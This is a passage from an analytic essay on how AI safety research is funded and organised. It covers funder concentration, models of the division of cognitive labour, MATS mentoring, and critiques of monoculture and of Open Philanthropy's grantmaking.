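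It also helped train some of the field's later judges. Gleave and Lawrence Chan, who was a graduate student at CHAI, both sat on the panel that rated prospective MATS mentors for Winter 2024-25. A 2016 grant thus had some influence, eight years later, on who was chosen to teach the next group of newcomers.

### How much of the money comes from one funder

A 2026 digest of AI safety funders gives an idea of how much depends on Coefficient Giving's judgement. These are the five largest funders in it, by expected giving in 2026 or actual giving in 2025:

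| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

The digest also includes six smaller funders, none of which gives more than $20 million in either year. On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied a little over 70% of the total in 2025 and would supply about 56% in 2026, even though its giving would more than double.

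Coefficient Giving puts its own total for 2025 at $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. The digest's compiler reached $400 million by adding up public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. The organisation's total covers technical safety, security and field-building, and may leave out some policy work. Even with the lower figure, Coefficient Giving's share for 2025 is about 70%.

The $1 billion forecast for Coefficient Giving in 2026 matches the organisation's own and looks solid, since it committed $352 million in August alone. The forecasts for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are much rougher. The compiler got Longview's $350 million by doubling its growth in the first half of the year, and estimated the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million from a planned $1 billion for all causes. If both gave only half the forecast amount, Coefficient Giving's share would be about two-thirds.

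The digest counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants, and the fund AISTOF makes some of its grants through another funder, Manifund. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, gets some of its starting money from people and funds already on the list. But the four funders other than Coefficient Giving are small, and removing them would lower the 2026 total by only about 2%.

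*2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, its main backer. Those donors can have their own preferences, but when they rely on the same grantmakers' advice, a new donor doesn't give a champion another chance to persuade someone. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it has blind spots that other funders could correct.

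### Has government money overtaken philanthropy?

The digest leaves out governments. A 2026 dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety includes them, and its compiler concludes that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. If so, the share of one philanthropic funder would matter much less.

The dataset runs from 2005 to June 2026 and covers 129 people and organisations in 18 research directions. Each row records one event, such as a paper, a grant or the founding of an organisation, with its year, its source and the compiler's confidence in it. The compiler searched recent years more thoroughly than early ones, which explains some of any rise in the number of events.

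The compiler keeps individual grants separate from funders' annual totals to avoid counting money twice. The 79 individual entries add up to $763.6 million: about $415 million from philanthropies, $339 million from governments and $9 million from a corporate fund. Philanthropies gave more than governments over the whole period, so the claim that governments overtook them depends on the years since 2023, when almost all the government money arrived.

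For those years, the dataset misses much of what the largest philanthropy gave. It lists $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy, but the funder's annual totals up to 2024 add up to about $304 million. Those totals are also incomplete. The 2024 entry is about $28 million, for technical safety, while Coefficient Giving now reports $168 million under a broader definition. The dataset has no annual total for 2025, and Coefficient Giving's $351 million for that year is more than all the government money in the dataset.

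The government figures err in the other direction, because the compiler often counts a program's whole budget at once. Canada's $36.5 million covers five years, or about $7 million a year. The UK AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until 2025) accounts for $159 million, including an initial £100 million and about $34 million (£27 million) for the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. But not all of the Alignment Project's money comes from government. The institute's £27 million total includes its partners' contributions, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* commits $7.5 million to the program.

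The claim may be true of 2023. Britain's £100 million dates from that year, when Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $42 million. By 2025 the claim was almost certainly false for grants to outside researchers. Those grants matter most to a champion, since government institutes also spend money on their own staff.

Government money gives champions another place to apply, though the people they apply to are not always different. The UK institute's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, and Irving was the institute's chief scientist. Irving and members of that team then founded Resolution with money from Coefficient Giving.

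### Can money change what researchers work on?

A grantmaker's judgement matters less if researchers ignore the money and work on what they like. The best evidence on this comes from medicine. The NIH accepts proposals on topics that scientists choose themselves, but it also issues calls for research on particular subjects. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, studied how scientists responded to those calls.

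Myers used NIH data from 2002 to 2009, according to the American Council on Science and Health. He measured how far a funding call was from a scientist's usual work by comparing its wording with the abstracts of the scientist's earlier papers. Scientists mostly applied to calls that resembled what they already did. Myers estimated the cost of getting scientists to change direction by looking at how much money it took to attract those whose earlier work was less similar to the call.

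Myers's model in *The Elasticity of Science* accounts for competition. A bigger grant attracts more applicants, which lowers each one's chance of winning. If the money and the number of equally good applicants both double, the average applicant can expect no more than before. To compare applications, Myers groups them by the institute that would fund them, the panel that reviewed them and the year.

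Getting scientists to change direction turned out to be expensive. According to the abstract of an early version of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. At that price, the $40 million in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call would move 40 scientists that far for one year.

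Targeted calls can still be worthwhile. The early version of *The Elasticity of Science* found that directed and undirected research had about the same costs and benefits. The published version (Myers, 2020) still finds large switching costs, but adds that they may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants.

It may take less funding to move alignment researchers to a new topic than medical researchers. Someone who trains and tests language models can use many of the same tools on a different question, while a biologist may need new equipment and years of training. Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2025 call that it had seen many researchers switch into safety and produce good work. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. But people who switch are often those who already wanted to, so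 we can't tell from these cases how much funding it would take to move the rest.

Newcomers probably differ even more from the scientists Myers studied. Myers measured distance from a scientist's earlier papers, so the results describe people who already had a specialty to leave. A student choosing between two MATS streams gives up little either way, so a place with a stipend may be enough to decide the choice. After a few years of building skills, papers and contacts in one area, the same person would have more to lose by moving.

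If so, a funder can influence the field more cheaply by paying for training places than by trying to redirect established researchers. The choice of mentors then matters more than one would expect from the small sums involved, because it determines which agendas people start on, when changing direction is still easy.

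## The view that concentrated backing speeds up testing

People who favour concentrated backing argue that a lone researcher's failure proves little, because there was nobody else to build the software, repeat the odd result or try the variations that might have worked. Suppose an agenda has a 30% chance of being workable. If it is workable, one researcher has a 5% chance of making it succeed within a few years, and a team of thirty has a 78% chance. If the lone researcher fails, an observer should lower the 30% only to 29%, since the researcher would probably have failed even if the agenda were workable. If the team fails, the observer should lower it to 9%.

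The team also needs a leader. A committed one can keep people on a problem after the first disappointing results, decide which tools to build, and teach things that seldom get into papers, such as how to tell a bug from a real negative result. Training programs make it easier to assemble such a team. MATS offered each summer 2026 fellow $12,000 for computing and a dedicated research manager, so a mentor with six fellows would gain six researchers and $72,000 for computing.

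Programs can even help people start organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research and has been a trainee and a mentor at MATS, thinks Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The remark comes from a MATS recruitment notice, but as a founder he is in a good position to judge.

### How a community should divide its labour

Philosophers of science have studied a more general version of this problem. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks how a community should divide its people among rival methods when everyone agrees that one method looks better. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule, who can either study X-ray photographs or build models and guess. They all think X-rays give an individual the better chance, so they all choose X-rays. Each choice is reasonable, but the chemists never find the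 structure because only model-building would have worked.

The chemists would have done better as a community if some of them had pursued a method they considered inferior. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move continents, yet a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it. The case is stronger evidence for the value of persistence than for faster testing, since du Toit kept the idea alive but did not settle the question quickly.

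To find the best split, Kitcher needs a formula for how a method's chance of success grows with the number of people, *n*, who work on it. One of his two candidates is

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the chance of success with unlimited people and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. The first recruits add the most. At the best split, one more person would add the same amount to either method. If *N* people are available and at most one of the methods can work, setting the two gains equal gives the number who should use the first method:

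*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

A community should therefore divide its people unless one method is far more promising, the workforce is tiny or extra people hardly help.

### Sixty researchers and two agendas

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Sixty researchers can work on agenda A or agenda B, at most one of which is workable. A is workable with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3. If *n* people work on a workable agenda, it succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*n*/20), the formula used for the 5% and 78% above.

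With 50 people on A and 10 on B, A's chance of success is 0.6 × 0.918 = 0.55 and B's is 0.3 × 0.393 = 0.12, for a total of 0.67. The same sum for other splits gives:

| People on A | People on B | Chance that one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 55 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 37 | 23 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.70 |

The best split is about 37 people on A and 23 on B. A split of 50 to 10 is only four percentage points worse, so a backer could misjudge the ideal split by a dozen people without doing much harm. Putting all 60 people on A is 14 points worse than the best split. The last ten people to join A raise its chance by only two points, while the first ten to join B would raise B's by twelve.

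The case for concentration is stronger if people can change agendas later. Suppose there is a second period of the same length and that work on an agenda adds up across periods. All sixty people could work on A in the first period and, if it has not succeeded, move to B in the second. The chance that one agenda succeeds by the end is 0.86, the same as if 37 people had worked on A and 23 on B throughout. But if all sixty stay on A for both periods, the chance is only 0.60.

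So when a field concentrates heavily on an agenda that fails, it loses a great deal unless people notice the failure and leave. Kitcher assumes that anyone can recognise whether an answer is correct, which is reasonable for the structure of a molecule. In alignment, however, a champion can often argue, perhaps correctly, that the experiment was too small or the models were too weak.

### Would researchers spread out by themselves?

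Backers would have less to do if researchers divided themselves sensibly without help, and Kitcher suggests that ambition might lead them to do so. Suppose researchers care only about winning a prize, and everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. A crowded method then becomes less attractive, because each person on it is less likely to win. In the sixty-researcher illustration, 48 would settle on A and 12 on B, giving a total chance of success of 0.68, compared with 0.57 if everyone chose the likelier agenda.

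Science has a reward system of roughly this kind, the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that the rule is especially good at spreading effort across research programs when a second success would bring society little extra benefit. Researchers weigh a program's chance of success against their own chance of getting the credit, so more join the promising programs but some still try the others.

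Ambition works less well when a method needs a critical mass. Suppose A and B each need 15 people to reach their full promise, and all 60 researchers are on A. Under Kitcher's second formula, in which the first few people achieve very little, someone who moved to B alone would have about a 0.4% chance of the prize, compared with 1% for staying, so nobody moves. If ten people moved together, each would have about a 2.2% chance.

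Kitcher's remedy is for a laboratory director to switch methods and take the junior members along. He concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a community more flexible. This is the closest the theory comes to a direct argument for champions, because a champion with a team can bring a neglected agenda the researchers it needs all at once. But Kitcher's directors change methods when the odds favour it. A champion who stays with an agenda through every disappointment has the same power over junior researchers and may use it to keep them on that agenda.

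Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, point out that the results in Kitcher's and Strevens's models also depend on researchers knowing what everyone else is working on and how likely each project is to succeed with any number of people. They built a simulation in which 500 researchers chose between an easier and a harder project with the same maximum chance of success. The total chance of success was highest when most of them worked on the harder project, because the easier one needed fewer people. When the researchers could see everyone's choices, they divided themselves well between the two.

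Muldoon and Weisberg then scattered the researchers over a map and let each see only colleagues within a certain distance. Seeing everyone required a radius of about 24 units. At 12 units or less, most researchers chose the easier project, and below 7 units nobody chose the harder one. Each researcher saw few people on the easier project and so thought it needed more help than it did.

Alignment researchers probably know more about one another's work than most scientists do, since the field is small and publishes surveys of itself. They know far less about the chances of success. Muldoon and Weisberg also let their simulated researchers disagree about how hard the projects were, and up to 12% of the 500 wrongly ended up on the easier project. With only 50 researchers, about 17% wrongly ended up on the harder one. A small field might therefore put too many people on a project that is unlikely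 to succeed.

The credit may also go to the wrong person. Rubin and Schneider argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that people credit whoever they hear about first, so well-connected researchers collect prestige for work that others did earlier. One of their examples is the standard computer model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which is named after Thomas Schelling although James Sakoda published a more general version first. Schelling later wrote a popular book that drew attention to the model. A newcomer who expects a well-known champion to get the credit has less reason to start a rival agenda, so the priority rule may add to the concentration it is supposed to prevent.

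A funder could correct some of these mistakes, because it sees applications from many agendas and can pay for the neglected ones. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues more broadly that the division of labor depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. But the funder needs estimates like the 0.6 and 0.3 in the illustration, and has nowhere to look them up. Muldoon and Weisberg observe that a project's underlying idea is either sound or faulty, so any probability in between is a bet about which it is.

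### Why stubborn researchers can help

The philosopher Kevin Zollman made a different case for stubbornness in papers published in 2007 and 2010. His worry was that a field might agree too soon. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain his model with a group of doctors who have an old drug and a new one. The old drug is known to work half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but all the doctors know is that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. The model then runs as follows:

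1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better.
2. Doctors whose belief is above 0.5 give the new drug to 1,000 patients. The others use the old drug.
3. The doctors count their successes and see the results of the colleagues they are linked to.
4. Each doctor uses Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to update their belief.
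5. The doctors repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have all gone back to the old drug or are all nearly certain that the new one is better.

The drugs are so similar that the better one looks worse in about 46% of batches. If a doctor's belief is 0.53 and the new drug then succeeds in only 480 of 1,000 patients, that belief drops to 0.49. The doctor goes back to the old drug and stops producing evidence about the new one. If every doctor does the same, the mistake becomes permanent because nobody collects the data that would reveal it.

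Zollman compared ways of linking the doctors. If all ten see every result, a few unlucky batches can put the whole group off the new drug. In a ring, each doctor sees only two neighbours' results, so a bad batch directly affects only three of them and the rest carry on. Zollman found that doctors in rings took longer to agree but were more often right.

Strong initial beliefs had a similar effect, since stubborn doctors kept using the new drug after bad results. But when Zollman combined strong beliefs with sparse links, the group could stay divided for as long as the simulation ran. Transient diversity helps, meaning a spread of approaches that lasts long enough for each to be tested and then gives way to agreement.

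Something like this happened with peptic ulcers. Researchers had suspected since the 1870s that bacteria caused them. In 1954, a prominent gastroenterologist examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and persuaded most of the field to drop the idea. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory about thirty years later and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

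### How often does the effect appear?

Zollman thought his ranking of networks held regardless of the gap between the two options. Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings and found that the benefit of sparse links often disappeared. In groups of ten doctors with 1,000 patients each, the benefit was below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and zero at 52.5% and above. At 52.5%, only about one batch of patients in twenty wrongly suggests that the new drug is worse, so the doctors don't need sparse links to protect them from misleading results.

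Larger groups also gained little accuracy from sharing less. With 100 doctors and the original, nearly identical drugs, groups that shared everything were right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Rings were always right but took 1,977 rounds, and few people would wait about a hundred times as long for less than one extra percentage point.

The effect was therefore confined to hard problems, with few researchers, little data and options that are difficult to tell apart. Alignment seems to fit that description, at least within a single agenda. Rosenstock and colleagues cite an experiment with people, by Mason, Jones and Goldstone, in which less connected groups also seemed to do better at difficult searches. But they warn that nobody has a good sense of which real communities resemble which model. Alignment has no obvious equivalent of the doctors' 1,000 clear successes and failures.

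Even for hard problems, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than keeping people uninformed. Researchers could share all their data while some stubbornly keep investigating the less promising theory, or the field could demand more evidence before accepting or rejecting anything. The first approach supports the case for champions, provided that they read their rivals' results. But some champions may resemble the biased agents in another model the paper describes, who simply try to win others over. Groups with biased agents did better when everyone was well connected, presumably because honest researchers' results reached more people.

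*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* treats habit, garbled communication and sparse networks as different ways of getting the same benefit. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that the same mechanisms can also delay agreement on a correct theory.

### Why the champions need comparable backing

In Zollman's model, all doctors treat the same number of patients, so a doctor in the minority produces as much evidence as anyone else and has a fair chance of changing colleagues' minds. In alignment, grants and training places largely determine how much evidence each researcher can produce, so a stubborn researcher without them may have little effect. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success. He could not get his results published,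 and the authorities eventually fined him. Despite his persistence, the field went on ignoring bacteria for another twenty years.

Stubborn champions therefore protect diversity only while several of them, with different agendas, have comparable backing. Their backing need not be equal. In the sixty-researcher illustration, B should get 23 of the 60 people even though it is half as likely as A to be workable. If A's champion already has 50 people and B's has 10, the stubbornness of A's champion does no good, because it keeps people on A when one more person on B would add over three times as much to the total chance of success as that person adds on A.

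Concentrated backing is therefore harder to defend for a whole field than for a single agenda. A backer who gives one neglected champion a team of twenty may be giving that agenda the test it needs. But if every backer then chooses the same champion, the other agendas go untested, however stubborn their supporters are.

### Alex Turner's stream

Alex Turner's MATS stream, Team Shard, shows what a champion with a team can produce and how hard it can be to say what the work has tested. It is named after shard theory, which Turner helped develop. The theory holds that training gives an AI system many smaller drives, or shards, rather than one overall goal. Each shard is active in certain situations and is strengthened when it leads to reward. If that is right, researchers might be able to influence which drives a system acquires without having to specify a single perfect goal.

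The stream became better known for steering vectors, which it helped pioneer for language models. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. To make a steering vector, researchers can run the model on two contrasting texts, such as one loving and one hateful, and subtract the second list from the first. If the lists were just (3, 5) and (1, 4), the vector would be (2, 1). Researchers can then push the model towards loving text, without retraining it, by adding the vector to its internal activity while it processes something new.

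Members of the stream used the method on GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, during the third MATS program, and later work applied it to Meta's Llama 2. A theorist working alone would have struggled to do as much. Alex Cloud was a fellow in the stream in summer 2024 and became a co-mentor in the next program. Turner and Cloud now run the stream together and offer each fellow a weekly meeting of about 45 minutes and a weekly team lunch.

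Fellows also describe learning things that papers leave out. Alex Infanger credits Cloud with teaching him to design, code and run experiments efficiently. Ariana Azarbal says she learned to form her own opinions about alignment and test them. Turner and Cloud picked these testimonials for a page that invites applications, so they probably come from the more satisfied fellows. Still, they suggest that the stream taught more than loyalty to a theory.

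It is much less clear that steering tested shard theory. If a model has separate drives, researchers might well be able to strengthen one by adding a vector. But adding a vector might also change its behavior if the model had a single goal and merely represented love and hate as different topics. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence for either view. In a sharper test, researchers would predict from a model's training which drives it should have and when each should take over, and would say beforehand which results would count against the theory.

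The stream's later work moved further from its starting point. Besides the steering papers, Turner and Cloud highlight research on confining computations to chosen parts of a network, on making it harder for a model to recover knowledge that developers have removed, and on how training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. Shard theory does not appear in any of these papers' titles. The team kept its name, but on this evidence the new work replaced the theory more than it tested it.

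Other researchers can use steering vectors whether or not they believe in shard theory, so a funder who backed Turner to get useful research would have reason to be pleased. His team's work is weaker evidence for the claim that concentrated backing makes an agenda succeed or fail sooner. The team could succeed without finding out whether shard theory is right, so a funder who wanted to know that would have learned much less.

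## The view that it narrows the field and makes it dependent on a few people

Critics of concentrated backing worry that it makes researchers think alike and leaves too many of them dependent on a few people's decisions. Either problem can occur without the other, since a single funder could support several rival schools of thought and many funders could all support the same one.

### A close community with shared assumptions

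Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University began studying the AI safety community in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, had recently set up a fund that gave the field a lot of money. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed recalls thinking that the money could boost a group that was already tight-knit and well placed to have influence.

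Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), examines how the community sustains itself and its ideas by looking at four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The merged groups include people interested in threats to human survival and followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and careers.

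Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's recruiting and its research reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and goes back to the same forums for papers on making the models safer.

The study has become a standard reference for concerns about monoculture in the field. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls it an ethnography and highlights its reports of close-knit networks, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk of monoculture. In episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*, Ahmed added that recruits tended to come from a few, mainly technical, disciplines and to have read the same few books. They also posted research on forums without peer review and quickly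 built on one another's posts.

This is good evidence that the community is close, but weaker evidence of a monoculture, because the researchers set out to describe the community, not to measure how often its members make the same mistakes. Cancer researchers all agree that cancer is dangerous, and many have read the same textbooks, but they still disagree about treatments. The important question for alignment is whether people share more specific assumptions about what dangerous systems will be like. Ahmed also considers many of the community's fears speculative, but a reader who takes them seriously can still accept the account of how the community works.

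Some insiders share the concern. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts in the field, who were asked to give their own views instead of deferring to others. Among the field's mistakes, they named insularity and too little independent thought. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics, which deals more with present-day harms such as discrimination, mostly stay within their own field. This shows a gap between the two fields, but researchers within AI safety could still disagree about a great deal.

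A close community can catch its own errors if outsiders check its work. Navaie found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is small and Navaie coded it alone, but even the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is only 28%.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* links this worry to funders and fashion. It quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. It also reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing, an older field, that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main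 funder, so the outlet had little to gain by criticising this circle.

The article also gives the case for insularity, which is mostly about speed. When choosing people for a new team, independent researcher Alex Altair found it much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years in other fields. These reasons don't resolve the worry about shared mistakes, but they explain why sensible people keep working this way.

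### Why easy problems could win without a champion

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the field has narrowed for a different reason, mainly a selection effect. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he compares most AI safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who join MATS or get a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when the sensors and feedback people rely on might mislead them. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has small but tangible results and feels that he is making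 progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that he has produced something, though it is hard to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

This effect could be strong. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and no mentor or funder favors either problem. Each year, 20% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one have enough results to continue. After one year, 10 people are left on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one. After two years, the numbers are 2 and 32, so 94% of the remaining researchers work on the easy problem.

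Wentworth both criticizes the narrowing and offers a rival explanation for it. Critics who blame champions would expect an agenda to grow because a well-known person has places to offer, even if results come slowly, while Wentworth's argument implies that it grows because results come quickly, whoever leads it. The two causes can work together. Alex Turner's stream had a champion, money and fellows, yet it moved from shard theory, which is hard to test, to steering vectors, which soon produced papers. Selection for quick results would explain that shift better than a champion's loyalty to a theory would.

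The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. If champions cause the narrowing, a program could give popular mentors fewer places. If selection causes it, limiting places would do little good, and Alice would need a longer grant from a funder willing to wait for results. She might also need a stubborn champion to keep her going. So on Wentworth's account, concentrated backing for a hard agenda could make the field more diverse.

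Even Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything. He thinks many newcomers "flinch" from hard problems before they have properly tried them. His example is Carol, who also studies latent knowledge and notices that a system could tamper with the sensors people use to check it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, can't see where to start, and returns to something easier. Her colleagues treat the easier work as useful, which is enough encouragement for her to keep doing it.

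He returns to champions when he discusses AI companies. In his account, a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly consults two prominent safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is extremely difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's views leave some room for racing, so the executive adopts those. The second thinker gains a rich backer because the theory suits the executive's plans, though both thinkers may be equally committed and persuasive.

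Wentworth blames much of the problem on recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities. He says these clubs attract fairly typical STEM students, and that making progress on the hardest problems requires roughly the skills of a physics PhD. He would recruit people with those skills into a community mostly separate from the current one. That would add a second set of assumptions to the field, but it could also create another close group whose members encourage one another.

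His argument has a large gap, which he acknowledges. He assumes that most current work misses the important problems and refers readers elsewhere for the reasons. The selection effect would favour easy problems whether or not they were the right ones, and he accepts that the easy problems might be the right ones. Alice may also have been right to quit, because a field wastes people's time if it keeps sending them to work on a problem that nobody can make progress on yet.

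### Open Philanthropy's part in the field's direction

Richard Ngo, who works on agent foundations, gives the largest funder a much bigger role. *What just happened?*, his 2026 retrospective on AI alignment, describes how a field that set out to make deep scientific discoveries came to focus on improving existing systems step by step. He holds Open Philanthropy partly responsible for this shift, particularly Holden Karnofsky, who directed its early AI safety grants.

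Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others developed agent foundations. He was unconvinced, largely because few people with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI. He changed his mind after prominent figures praised *Superintelligence*, and Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant in 2015. Ngo thinks Karnofsky should have concluded that MIRI had understood the issue early and deserved generous support. Instead, by Ngo's account, he kept sizing grants according to the recipients' prestige.

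Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley about eleven times as much. In 2017, it gave MIRI $3.75 million, various university groups almost $10 million, and OpenAI $30 million in return for a board seat for Karnofsky. MIRI received about 9% of those three amounts combined. Daniel Dewey, who assessed the work for Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that agent foundations "has not gained much support among AI researchers" and so would not do much to attract new people.

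Dewey's reasoning could make a popular agenda more popular. If a funder backs work that mainstream researchers already respect, that work gains staff and papers, and then looks more respectable at the next review. The same reasoning works against some champions, such as Yudkowsky, who had argued for his agenda longer than almost anyone but did not have the endorsements Open Philanthropy was looking for.

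Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties in its notice of the OpenAI grant. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Disclosure lets outsiders take such ties into account, but it doesn't provide an independent second opinion on the grant.

Ngo considers whether OpenAI was so large that it would have redirected the field anyway, and answers that its authority on alignment came partly from the people who chose to associate with it. He also argues that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant mattered more than it seemed to at the time. The grant was equal to 3% of the billion dollars OpenAI's backers had pledged, but Ngo cites a report that OpenAI received only $133 million in donations, which would make the grant more than a fifth of the total.

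In the comments, Wei Dai, whose early work on decision theory Ngo admires, replied that MIRI had its own bad strategy, to build a self-improving "friendly" AI with a small team and perhaps only one philosopher. On this view, more money in 2016 would have paid for that attempt. Ngo questioned whether MIRI still had the plan by then. He added that it would have failed gracefully, because the first step was to solve the theoretical problems.

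Others doubted that agent foundations deserved more money. One early contributor to the subject called it an "extremely fun field of math/philosophy" with little connection to the systems that companies build. Another reader thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a simple theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people might have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin, though he accepted that some subjects stay messy.

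One commenter also objected that events had vindicated Amodei and Christiano, who expected powerful AI to come from scaling up existing methods. Ngo conceded the prediction but distinguished it from the research strategy that came with it, since people can be right about how AI will develop and still choose the wrong way to make it safe. The commenter listed several promising lines of safety research, including singular learning theory, and Ngo pointed out that none of them required hands-on work with language models.

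Ngo admits that he could seem to be promoting his own subject, but says he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety. The grant figures support his claim that Open Philanthropy made agent foundations a small part of a growing field. They cannot show that a larger share would have produced more, which most of the comments dispute. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to the retrospective, reproduces Ngo's list of strategies that he thinks repeat old mistakes, including trusting Anthropic as people once trusted OpenAI.

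### MATS's reply: "download but don't defer"

MATS responded to the worry about conformity in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, May 2023), which accepted that uncritical trainees could lower the quality of thinking in the field. MATS told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn their mentor's view of the problem without taking it on trust. It also encouraged them to treat their research project as their own.

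MATS tried to expose fellows to other views, partly with seminars that included speakers who disagreed with one another. Fellows usually shared an office with their stream, but MATS split streams up for housing and discussion groups. Fellows also spent far more time with one another than with their mentors. One month into the in-person program, each fellow had to submit a research plan that named the danger they hoped to reduce, explained how the project would help, and set out what they would produce and when.

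These measures are sensible, especially the mixed housing, since a fellow may find it easier to admit doubts to a housemate than to a mentor. The research plan may help by making fellows state the assumptions behind their projects, but a fellow who defers to the mentor can copy the mentor's answers. Fellows also still have a reason to keep quiet, because mentors have a say over extensions.

Kidd's only evidence that the measures work is that several fellows changed mentors during the program when their interests diverged. He doesn't say how many did, or out of how many. It matters that fellows could leave a mentor, but the great majority could still have deferred to theirs.

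Deference is hard to measure because it can look like learning. A fellow who agrees with their mentor more at the end of the program than at the start may have deferred, or may have been persuaded by good arguments. MATS could ask each fellow to write the best case against their mentor's agenda before and after the program, and have people from other streams grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. Fellows who learned without deferring should write a stronger case the second time.

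A commenter on *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* thought the program should worry less about deference. The commenter argued that if the field is making any progress, some people must know more than others, and beginners should expect to learn from them at first. The commenter also suspected that beginners who rely on one another instead can spread naive ideas. Kidd agreed that mentors' accumulated knowledge is extremely useful for producing original researchers, and said that MATS had generally not accepted fellows without a mentor. MATS's measures are therefore meant to keep fellows from deferring for too long, and it doesn't claim to avoid deference altogether.

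### Dependence on one funder

In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars argues against depending on a single large funder. He would rather see a second funder as large as Coefficient Giving is now in 2027 than see Coefficient Giving double in size, even though total funding would be the same.

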